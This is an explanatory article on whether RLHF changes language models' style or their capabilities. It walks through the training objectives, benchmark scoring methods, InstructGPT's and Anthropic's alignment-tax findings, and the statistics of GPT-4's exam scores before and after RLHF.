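# Does RLHF change a model's style or its capabilities? Evidence from published model evaluations

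## What RLHF trains, and what counts as style or capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards answers that people prefer. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. RLHF became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and said it had used RLHF to train it. Developers now use RLHF alongside several other kinds of training.

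What RLHF does for a model has long been disputed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI and Hugging Face, argues against RLHF's early reputation as "just style transfer", partly on the ground that RLHF done well also raises benchmark scores. The book also quotes a note from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who found that preference tuning improved human ratings but lowered benchmark results. Both reports can be true, since they concern different models and training recipes. Comparing them requires knowing which stage of training each measurement covers and what each score counts.

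### From base model to tuned model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model only continues text. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then drifts to other subjects, including a senator from Arizona and a deadline in gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute made by further training a Llama 3.1 model, answers the same prompt in two sentences, saying that Bush was president and giving the dates of his two terms. The tuned model is far more useful to a person with a question, but both models name Bush, so on this prompt the tuned model shows no knowledge of who was president that the base model lacked.

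Post-training is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write or select example answers to prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. The loss (the quantity that training minimizes) is the same as in pretraining, but the data are different, and developers usually compute the loss only on the answers so that the model learns to reply rather than to write the user's questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this step to begin turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. For Meta's Llama 2-Chat, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, stopped at 27,540 examples after noticing that the model's own answers were often as good as the ones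 their annotators wrote. They then had the annotators judge answers instead.

Those judgements are the human feedback in RLHF. At Meta, annotators wrote prompts, chose the better of two answers from different variants of the model, and rated how much better it was on a four-point scale. The company gathered about 1.4 million such comparisons. OpenAI asked its labellers to rank between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The judgements are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

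Human raters are too slow to score every answer that a model writes during training, so developers fit a second model to predict their choices. This reward model is a language model whose last layer gives out a single number in place of next-token probabilities. It rests on an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For each pair, training lowers this loss:

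loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, "chosen" and "rejected" are the answers the rater preferred and turned down, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to answer y. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. If the two answers get equal scores, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that a rater picks it is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding ten to every score would not change the loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. A reward therefore predicts which answer a rater would pick only when compared with another answer's reward, and does not measure quality on an absolute scale.

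The reinforcement learning comes last. It needs prompts but no further human labels (InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer as a whole, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The aim is to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where π is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. As before, x is a prompt; y is now an answer that π writes, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over answers that π writes, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives to answer y after prompt x. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number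 β sets the price of parting. An answer that π makes ten times as probable as π_ref did has a log ratio of 2.3 and so costs 2.3β in reward. Meta set β at 0.01 for its two smaller chat models and at 0.005 for the larger ones.

Without this KL penalty, training could push the model toward answers unlike any the raters saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Touvron and colleagues found the penalty useful against answers that get high scores from the reward model but low scores from people. The penalty also keeps the tuned model's behavior close to the SFT model's.

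Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, and turn that solution round to express the reward through the tuned model's own probabilities. The reward of an answer becomes β times the log of the ratio between its probability under π and its probability under π_ref, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so drops out of any comparison. Put into the pairwise loss, this gives:

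loss = −log σ( β log[ π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ] − β log[ π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ] )

Training with DPO raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. Developers can run it on a stored file of comparisons without sampling new answers during training, and many makers of open models adopted it for that reason. The term "preference tuning" covers both DPO and RLHF. Neither formula has a term for correctness, so whether an answer is correct affects training only to the extent that it influences the rater.

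Unlike RLHF, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later addition to post-training, bases the reward on a check, such as whether the final number matches the correct answer or the program passes its tests. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then preference tuning, then a small round of RLVR, so more than one stage shaped its tidy answer about President Bush.

### Two benchmarks and two ways of marking

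Many of the published comparisons use MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with levels from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Many of the questions come from practice papers for real examinations. One of the easier questions is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 (76). Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and the paper's rough estimate for experts is 89.8%. MMLU was designed to measure knowledge that models pick up in pretraining, so large gains from RLHF, a later and much smaller stage of training, would be hard to show on it.

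GSM8K tests whether a model can solve school mathematics word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected about 8,500 of them in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A typical problem might ask how many tennis balls someone has after starting with five and buying two cans of three. The arithmetic is simple, but a solution takes between two and eleven steps, and the large models of 2021 often made mistakes along the way. The model writes out its working, and the marker checks the final number. About 7,000 of the problems form a public training set and about 1,000 form the test set. Developers can therefore train on problems very similar to those in the test, which matters for any before-and-after comparison.

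Evaluators can score a multiple-choice question in two ways. In log-likelihood scoring, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the model's choice, and the model writes no reply. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-3 this way. A variant compares the probabilities of the full text of each option. In generated-answer scoring, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the chosen letter. For example, the Tülu 3 team's MMLU prompt asks for concise reasoning, then a closing sentence that names the letter in a fixed wording.

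These methods can give the same model different scores. Log-likelihood scoring uses the model's ranking of the four letters, so it works even if the model would have opened its answer with a polite sentence, but it gives the model no chance to reason before choosing. Generated-answer scoring allows reasoning, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the program cannot find it in the output. Lambert warns that a change in formatting alone can take a model's score from 60% to near zero. He adds that log-likelihood scoring is more common for base models, which lack the question-and-answer format, while generated answers are standard after post-training. A table that sets a base model's usual score beside a chat model's may therefore be comparing results from different scoring methods.

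Scores also vary when the same evaluation is repeated. When the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 team repeated evaluations of reasoning models under a constant set-up, most scores had a standard deviation between 0.25 and 1.5 points. MMLU was among the most stable, at about 0.2. Changing the prompt or sampling settings can move a score by more than this run-to-run variation.

### What "improves capabilities" can mean

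In the loosest sense, a capability gain is a higher score when the base model and the tuned model are given the same questions in the same wording. This comparison is easy to run and practical, since most users type a question and expect a reply. But the base model may fail because the prompt doesn't show what kind of text it is. The largest GPT-3 model scored 37.7% on MMLU with the question alone and 43.9% with up to five solved examples before it (a few-shot prompt), though its weights were the same both times. If a tuning stage had produced those six points, someone would have reported them as a gain in knowledge.

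A stricter comparison gives each model its best prompt. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this with human ratings. Labellers preferred the large InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a good few-shot prompt 71% of the time. These are preferences rather than test scores, but they show that a prompt can recover part of what looked like the effect of training. Two authors each spent an hour looking for prompts and used the reward model to choose the best one. A longer search might have narrowed the gap further, so this kind of comparison can only show a gain over the prompts that were tried.

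In the most demanding sense, a capability change means that the tuned model solves problems the base model fails no matter how often it is sampled. If a base model solves a problem once in fifty attempts and training makes it succeed nearly every time, the user benefits greatly, but the base model could already find the solution. Elicitation means using prompting or training to draw out an ability that a model already has. Researchers test for it with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. MMLU is useless for this test because twenty random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 99.7% of the time. Problems with open answers, such as those in GSM8K, are much better suited. Researchers still dispute whether large-scale reinforcement learning goes beyond elicitation. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning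 from human feedback and post-training*, calls this the core question about that kind of training.

A claim that RLHF "improves capabilities" can be true in the loosest of these senses and false in the strictest, and many arguments about it arise because people have different senses in mind.

### What counts as style

Here, style means an answer's length, format (headings, lists, bold type) and tone, and how readily the model answers at all. Lambert prints two answers that illustrate differences in length and format. Both are from the 70B version of Tülu 3, which was asked what RLHF is, and the only difference in training is whether preference tuning had followed SFT. After SFT alone, the model wrote four plain paragraphs. After DPO, it wrote a longer answer with numbered points, bold labels, a list of applications and a list of challenges. Lambert judges the information in the two answers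 to be similar.

Readiness to answer belongs on the list because training sets it directly. In one SFT example from Touvron and colleagues, a user asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, and the annotator writes a polite refusal as the target response. A model trained to decline or hedge more often will lose marks on an exam that scores generated answers, even on questions it could answer correctly. Log-likelihood scoring would still produce a letter choice for those questions.

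Style and capability sometimes overlap. Showing the steps of a calculation is a stylistic choice, which a rater may like for the same reason as a tidy list. It also helps a language model get the right answer, because each step it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. For example, if someone has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, a model that must give the total in one token has to produce 11 in a single step. If it can first write that the two cans hold six balls, it only has to add 5 and 6. Lambert makes this a main objection to the "just style" view, noting that base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to write long chains of reasoning go on to score higher across a range of reasoning tests. Preference training that only taught a model to show its steps could raise its GSM8K score in the same way without changing its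 log-likelihood score on MMLU.

A further weakness of most published comparisons is that they compare a base model with a finished one, so the difference combines the effects of SFT, preference tuning and, in recent models, RLVR. SFT alone can change a mathematics score substantially. In *TinyGSM* (2023), fine-tuning Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K with Python solutions raised its GSM8K test score from 44.6% to 68.2%. That gain of about 24 points involved no preference comparisons or reward model. Crediting a gain to RLHF requires scores from the model after SFT but before preference tuning, obtained with the same prompt and marking. Ouyang and colleagues kept that intermediate model and had labellers rate it. The labellers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a good prompt, the SFT model and then the RLHF models.

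## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant: the first measurements, 2022

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published benchmark scores for language models before and after RLHF. OpenAI's models lost points on several public tests, and the company changed its training method to recover them. Anthropic's larger models gained points without any such change. The models are now of historical interest only, but the two papers raised a question that is still open about the alignment tax, a loss of benchmark performance that comes from tuning a model to be helpful or safe. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI worried that a high tax would tempt people to keep using untuned models.

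### InstructGPT: ratings up, several benchmarks down

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every size. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. A second group of labellers, who had supplied none of the training data, had much the same preferences, so the result did not depend on the tastes of the roughly 40 contractors whose judgements went into training.

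Those ratings cover the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering, which is what most benchmarks contain. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of two collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, and had labellers compare the resulting models with InstructGPT. They preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model. Training on benchmark-style tasks improved ratings far less than training on ratings did, which is a reason not to assume that benchmark scores and ratings rise together.

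The table below shows the 175B models' scores, out of 100, on eight public tests with solved examples in the prompt. "PPO" is plain RLHF, and "PPO-ptx" is the modified version that OpenAI adopted for InstructGPT.

| Test | How the model answers | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | writes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing facts in a passage) | writes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
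| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | writes | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | writes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | writes | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| HellaSwag (the likeliest ending of a paragraph) | fixed options | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | fixed options | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
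| SST (positive or negative film reviews) | fixed options | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

After plain RLHF, the model scored about 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 13 on translation, 9 on QuAC and 7 on DROP. The drop on WSC was similarly large, but it amounts to only 15 answers because the test has 104 questions. The score on RTE, another small test, rose by almost 10 points.

Some of the drop in benchmark scores came before any reinforcement learning. On HellaSwag, the SFT model scored 5 points below GPT-3, and the PPO model scored slightly above the SFT model. On SQuADv2, the SFT model lost 4 points and the PPO model lost another 14. These differences only approximate the effect of each stage, because RLHF started from a different SFT model than the one in the table. The model in the table was trained on the example answers for 16 epochs, while the one used to start RLHF was trained on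 them for two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

All the large losses were on tests where the model had to write its answer. On the fixed-option tests, which use log-likelihood scoring, plain RLHF lowered one score by 3 points, raised another by 10 and left a third unchanged. On the written-answer tests, a formula compared the first line of the model's reply with a reference answer. For the three reading tests that formula is F1, a measure of shared words, which can give a correct answer a lower score for being wordy. For example, one DROP question asks which age group was the second largest in a city, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". If a model answers correctly in a nine-word sentence that includes those three words, its precision (the share of its words that match) is 1/3 and its recall (the share of the reference that it covers) is 1. Its F1 is then 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1)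 = 0.5, half the full score.

On DROP, with no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the SFT model 15.8. When the prompt included four other passages with questions and short answers, the SFT model scored 35.9 and the gap disappeared. The SFT model could apparently still do the task but had been answering in the wrong form. The PPO model also improved, from 13.1 to 27.8, but stayed well short of GPT-3 given the same examples. The scores don't show whether RLHF had taught the PPO model habits that a few examples could not override or had made it worse at reading.

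The grading method could also exaggerate RLHF's gains. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. When other language models graded the answers, 25% of GPT-3's were both true and informative, compared with 27% of the SFT model's and 75% of the PPO model's. Ouyang and colleagues thank two researchers in their acknowledgements for pointing out that the automatic grades overstated the gains. Human graders also found an improvement, which the paper describes as small but significant.

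### How pretraining text reduced the losses

PPO-ptx adds one term to the objective for RLHF:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + γ · E_pretrain[ log π(t) ]

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty, as before. In the third, t is a random passage from GPT-3's pretraining text, log π(t) is the log probability that the model being trained assigns to it, and γ sets the term's weight. This third term is the pretraining objective, applied during RLHF.

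Each training step combines two sets of changes to the weights. PPO computes the first from a batch of scored answers, as in plain RLHF. The second comes from the ordinary next-token loss on a batch of pretraining passages, and would make those passages more probable. The trainer multiplies the second set by γ, which OpenAI fixed at 27.8, and adds it to the first before updating the weights. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time.

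With solved examples in the prompt, adding extra pretraining to RLHF brought the 175B model back to GPT-3's level on SQuADv2 and slightly above it on QuAC. The model remained 2 points behind GPT-3 on DROP and 3 behind on translation. Without examples, it recovered less. Its DROP score rose from 13.1 to 15.2, against GPT-3's 27.5. Labellers' preferences hardly changed. On HellaSwag, the model scored 3 points above GPT-3, but the table has no GPT-3 model that received the extra pretraining without RLHF, so some of that gain may not come from human feedback.

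Ouyang and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3B model. They removed the pretraining term, used the original GPT-3 as the reference model and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. When they instead left β unchanged and set γ to 20 or more, both scores recovered and the reward fell only a little. They concluded that the pretraining data themselves were critical.

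The two formulas suggest why. The KL penalty is averaged over the model's answers to customer prompts, and more than 96% of OpenAI's data was in English, so the average depends very little on how the model translates a French sentence. All tasks share the same weights, so a change that improves an English email can make the translation worse with little effect on the penalty. The pretraining term is computed on broad web text, so it does reflect such damage.

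The KL penalty also does little to keep a model from dropping answers it used to give. Suppose the reference model divides its probability equally between two answers and the tuned model writes only one of them. The KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69, which at OpenAI's usual β of 0.02 subtracts 0.014 points from the reward. If raters favored that answer just 51% of the time, writing it always instead of half the time would gain 0.02 points, which is more than the penalty. In the pretraining term, by comparison, log π(t) falls without limit as the probability of a real passage approaches zero. Strengthening the KL penalty also lowers the reward, because the penalty restrains the same answers that the reward is meant to change, while the pretraining term acts mostly on other text.

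Mixing pretraining data into RLHF slows the decline in benchmark scores but may not stop it. When OpenAI trained the 1.3B model for twice as long with this mixing, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### Anthropic's assistant, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether alignment training compromises a model's capabilities. They wrote that for large models the answer seemed to be "an almost-categorical no".

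Anthropic trained seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. It did not use SFT on human-written answers. Instead, it started from models trained to behave as if a prompt full of exemplary conversations preceded every request, which the team considered close to ordinary prompting. Crowdworkers then talked with an assistant and chose between two replies at each turn. In one set of conversations, they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In another, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the worse one. Anthropic used PPO for the reinforcement learning and mixed in no pretraining text. The KL coefficient was 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's, and the team thought that even this might be unnecessary.

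Bai and colleagues used MMLU and six other tests for the before-and-after comparison. In Lambada, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most likely ending. OpenBookQA and the easy and challenge parts of ARC consist of multiple-choice science questions. TriviaQA consists of factual questions without answer options. Bai and colleagues plotted the average accuracy against model size, once with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and once with a few.

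RLHF lowered the average zero-shot score of small models and raised that of the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters. These two improved on every test except TriviaQA. With examples in the prompt, they did about as well after RLHF as before.

The large RLHF models outperformed their base models when given only the question, but on average this advantage disappeared when both were given a few solved questions first. If RLHF had added new knowledge of science or law, the advantage should have remained. The simplest reading is that the examples led the base model to give the sort of answer that the tuned model already gave without them.

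On some tests, part of the contrast between small and large models comes from the prompt format. Accuracy rises sharply at a certain size, and Bai and colleagues attribute this to their prompt, which listed the answer options. Listing them tends to help large models and hurt small ones, so they call the resulting curve arguably misleading. A likely reason is that a small model cannot connect the letter B with the text beside it in a list, and does better if the evaluator just compares how probable each option is as a continuation. Base and tuned models saw the same layout, so the layout alone cannot explain a gap between two models of the same size. It could still widen the gap if practice at answering questions makes a list of options easier to handle.

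Small models were also at a disadvantage in training. Almost all the comparisons involved replies from 52B models. A preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) trained on those replies had few examples resembling a 13-million-parameter model's writing, so its scores for such writing are less reliable. Bai and colleagues raise this caveat, and they also found small models harder to train stably. A small model's alignment tax might be lower if the feedback concerned its own answers.

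RLHF also lowered the coding scores of small models and raised those of large ones. Anthropic applied the same RLHF, in which hardly any of the conversations involved programming, to models that had already had extra training on Python code. It tested them on HumanEval, where a model reads the first line of a Python function and a description of its purpose, writes the rest, and passes if the code runs correctly. The team compared the 52B models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, using the best of ten combinations of sampling settings for each model at each k. The RLHF model scored higher at every k from 1 to 100.

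That comparison is unusually fair to the base model, but the RLHF model's advantage at k = 100 does not necessarily mean that RLHF let it solve problems that were previously beyond it. When the team gave the untuned code model a prompt containing some sample conversations and a couple of coding examples, it did slightly better than the RLHF model at many values of k. The team describes the gains from RLHF as modest. When they put buggy code in the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse code, the RLHF model did no better than the untuned one.

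Another measurement showed a loss that question-answering tests can miss. Bai and colleagues took popular and unpopular answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, and computed the probability each model assigned to them. After RLHF, the models separated the popular answers from the unpopular ones more clearly, but they were worse at predicting the text of both. Predicting text is the task that pretraining teaches, and OpenAI had added its extra term to prevent this kind of loss.

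### What the tax depends on

Plain RLHF lowered the scores of OpenAI's largest model the most on several benchmarks, whereas Anthropic's results suggest that large models avoid such losses. Bai and colleagues even warn that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. With examples in the prompt, OpenAI's 1.3B, 6B and 175B models lost about 11, 10 and 18 points on SQuADv2, and about 10, 6 and 13 on translation. The largest model also lost the most on DROP, QuAC and HellaSwag. It had more to lose because it started from higher scores, but it was also more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest model, which lost nothing on average.

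The recipes differed in many ways that could matter. OpenAI used a 6B reward model to judge a 175B model's answers, while Anthropic trained preference models as large as 52B. Only OpenAI began with human-written demonstrations. OpenAI's prompts came from paying customers, while Anthropic's came from crowdworkers' conversations with an assistant and from a language model's imitations of the crowdworkers' prompts. Neither lab varied all of these factors one at a time, so the two papers don't show which mattered most. However, Anthropic's large models kept their scores with no pretraining mix and a much weaker KL penalty, so neither safeguard is always necessary.

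The choice of tests probably explains a good part of the disagreement. OpenAI's largest losses were on translation and on reading questions scored by word overlap, and Anthropic's set includes neither. OpenAI did not report MMLU. Both companies ran TruthfulQA, and RLHF improved both companies' large models on it. Of the seven tests in Anthropic's average, OpenAI reported only HellaSwag. After plain RLHF, the zero-shot HellaSwag score of OpenAI's 175B model fell from 78.1 to 74.3, while Anthropic's large models improved. But the companies scored the test differently. OpenAI measured the probability the model gave each ending as a continuation of the paragraph, which is close to what pretraining teaches. Anthropic listed the options and asked the model to choose, which suits a model trained to answer questions. RLHF could lower the first kind of score and raise the second without changing how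 well the model understands the paragraph.

The two studies are poor evidence that every aligned model loses a fixed amount of ability. The losses varied with the training method and the scoring method, and model size had opposite effects at the two companies. The studies are also poor evidence that RLHF adds ability, since Anthropic's gains shrank or disappeared when the base model had a good prompt.

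Later research has mostly looked for ways to reduce the tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) studies model averaging, which blends a model's weights from before and after RLHF. In an even blend, weights of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.4. Unlike PPO-ptx, averaging needs no pretraining text or further training. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that averaging helps most when the old and new tasks are similar, because the two models have then learned different features that are useful for both tasks, and the blended model can use more of these features than either model alone.

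By 2025, some researchers had turned to the stage before preference tuning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT caused a severe alignment tax on benchmarks outside the training domain, including GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA. The paper proposes a form of SFT that keeps the model closer to its earlier state, which reduced the tax without eliminating it and gave DPO a better starting point. The tax from ordinary SFT agrees with OpenAI's HellaSwag results, in which the SFT model's score fell further than the RLHF model's. Losses as well as gains can therefore come from SFT rather than RLHF, so the stage-by-stage scores that the developers of Tülu and OLMo later published are useful for tracing both.

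Researchers were still studying the alignment tax in August 2026. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic collected for its 2022 assistant. Its method, BALIGN, selects preference pairs for DPO that should produce a large gain in preferred behavior while causing the model to forget little of what it could do before. The paper compares BALIGN with training on all the pairs, on a random subset, and on subsets chosen by other selection rules. The approach assumes that some comparisons damage a model's existing capabilities more than others. If so, two companies could run the same algorithm on models of the same size and lose different amounts of capability because their raters had judged different conversations.

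## GPT-4: the same exams before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) compares GPT-4's scores before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions of 28 exams and exam sections written for people. These include law school admission and sommelier theory exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam performance comes mainly from pretraining and that RLHF did not significantly affect it.

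The best-known scores in OpenAI's report come from two different models. The RLHF model scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, which is not among the 28 sections in the comparison. The base model scored 86.4% on MMLU and 92.0% on GSM8K, with solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4 could therefore solve about nine in ten of GSM8K's school math problems before any preference tuning, although OpenAI had mixed part of the GSM8K training set into its pretraining data.

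A comparison with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, also suggests that GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pretraining. OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 using a standard version of ChatGPT, which had already been through RLHF. That version scored 58% on the theory exam for certified sommeliers. GPT-4's base model scored 83.2% on the same exam without any RLHF, and the RLHF model scored 86.2%, so nearly all of the improvement over ChatGPT came before RLHF.

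### How the models took the exams

OpenAI used recent past papers and commercial practice exams. For most sections it obtained two exams, tested prompts and settings on one, and ran the other once for the final score. Each few-shot prompt contained solved questions from a similar exam, with a reference explanation for every answer.

The sample prompt for AP Art History, for example, opens with the heading "ANSWER KEY", followed by five solved problems. (AP, or Advanced Placement, exams cover college-level courses taught in American high schools.) Each problem has a question, four lettered options, a paragraph of explanation and a sentence giving the correct letter. The prompt ends with a sixth problem, stopping where the explanation should start. The model writes that explanation, up to 512 tokens long, and then a letter. OpenAI sampled the explanations at a temperature of 0.3, a setting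 that mostly picks the most likely next token but allows some randomness.

This format suits a base model because, after five solved problems in an answer key, the most likely continuation is an explanation and an answer letter. The prompt supplies the format that post-training would otherwise have taught. It also makes both models reason before they answer, so the RLHF model gets no special advantage from having learned to show its steps.

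The comparison can't show how much RLHF helped GPT-4 answer questions without examples in the prompt, because OpenAI published exam scores only for prompts with examples. Anthropic's large RLHF models of 2022 had outscored their base models without examples but roughly matched them with examples. Even after RLHF, GPT-4 benefited from examples. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) had it answer practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam with a single letter and no explanation. It scored 83.8% on one set without examples and 86.7% with five. A base model would probably gain more from examples because it hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions.

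Individual scores are less certain because OpenAI did not collect answers the same way in every run and does not state which method it used for the base model. It usually took the answer letter straight from the explanation, but because of mismatched code, some runs generated the letter in a separate step at temperature zero. These included the runs without image input for AP Chemistry, the chemistry olympiad and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for entry to graduate school. Three of the largest gains after RLHF were on these exams. OpenAI believes the mismatch had minimal effect, and the same code also handled SAT Math and AP Environmental Science, where the score fell.

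The RLHF scores in the comparison match those OpenAI lists elsewhere for the version of GPT-4 without vision. On the chemistry olympiad, for example, that version got 38 of 60 questions right, while the version with vision got 36. Where a question had a graph, the text-only model saw a tag with a meaningless filename. A common failure on AP Statistics was to reply that it could not answer the question without the graph. A more cautious model might do this more often and lose marks, but GPT-4's AP Statistics score rose slightly after RLHF, from 60.0% to 62.5%.

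### Which scores moved

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average score did. These are the seven largest changes, with the number of correct answers calculated from the percentages and the number of questions on each exam.

| Exam (multiple choice) | Questions | Base | RLHF | Correct answers, base to RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | 35 to 43 |
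| AMC 12 (high school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | 5 to 8 |
| USNCO (chemistry olympiad, local section) | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | 31 to 38 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | 23 to 27 |
| AP Physics 2 | 45 | 62.2% | 71.1% | 28 to 32 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | 30 to 26 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | 27 to 23 |

Scores rose on 13 of the 28 sections and fell on 15. The average change, ignoring direction, was about 5.5 points. Most of these exams are too short to show that RLHF made GPT-4 better at chemistry or worse at economics. On a 25-question exam, each answer is worth 4 points. The 12-point gain on AMC 12 is three more correct answers, and the 13-point loss on AP Microeconomics is four fewer. The version of GPT-4 with vision scored 90.0% on AP Microeconomics, the same as the base model.

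A simple calculation shows how much movement chance alone could produce. Suppose two equally able models take an exam of n questions, and each has probability p of getting any question right, independently of the other. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is

√( 2p(1 − p) / n )

For AMC 12, with p = 0.26 (the average of the two scores) and n = 25, the formula gives 0.12, or 12 points, which matches the change OpenAI observed. Across all 28 sections, it predicts a typical difference of about 8 points (the root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight), and the actual figure is about 6.6. The differences are therefore no larger than two equally able models could produce by chance.

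The formula overstates the role of chance, because both models answered the same questions and probably agreed on the easiest and the hardest. Some of the changes may therefore be real. For instance, scores rose on both chemistry exams, by a total of 15 correct answers. But a search for patterns in 28 results is likely to find one, and the mathematics exams show no pattern. On GRE Quantitative, SAT Math, AP Calculus BC, AMC 10 and AMC 12 together, the base model got 118 of 193 questions right and the RLHF model got 117.

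Scores also shift when the questions stay the same. The multiple-choice part of AP English Literature contains no images, but GPT-4 got 38 of 55 questions right without vision and 40 with vision, a difference of nearly 4 percentage points. Scores changed by less than that after RLHF on 11 of the 28 exam sections.

### How precise the average is

The two averages differ by 0.3 points. Whether that rules out a real effect depends on how much the average difference could vary by chance. The 28 differences have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 1.3 points (6.8/√28). The 95% confidence interval extends about 2.05 standard errors to either side of the mean, from roughly −2.3 to +2.9 points.

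The results are therefore compatible with a small average loss, a small average gain or no change, but hard to reconcile with an average effect of 5 or 10 points in either direction. For multiple-choice exams, they fit OpenAI's statement that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability".

The interval depends on treating the 28 sections as independent draws from a larger population of similar exams. They were not drawn at random, and 15 are AP exams. Several are also closely related, including three sommelier papers, three parts of the SAT, and two contests in the same mathematics series. If RLHF affects related exams in the same way, there are fewer than 28 independent results and the interval should be wider.

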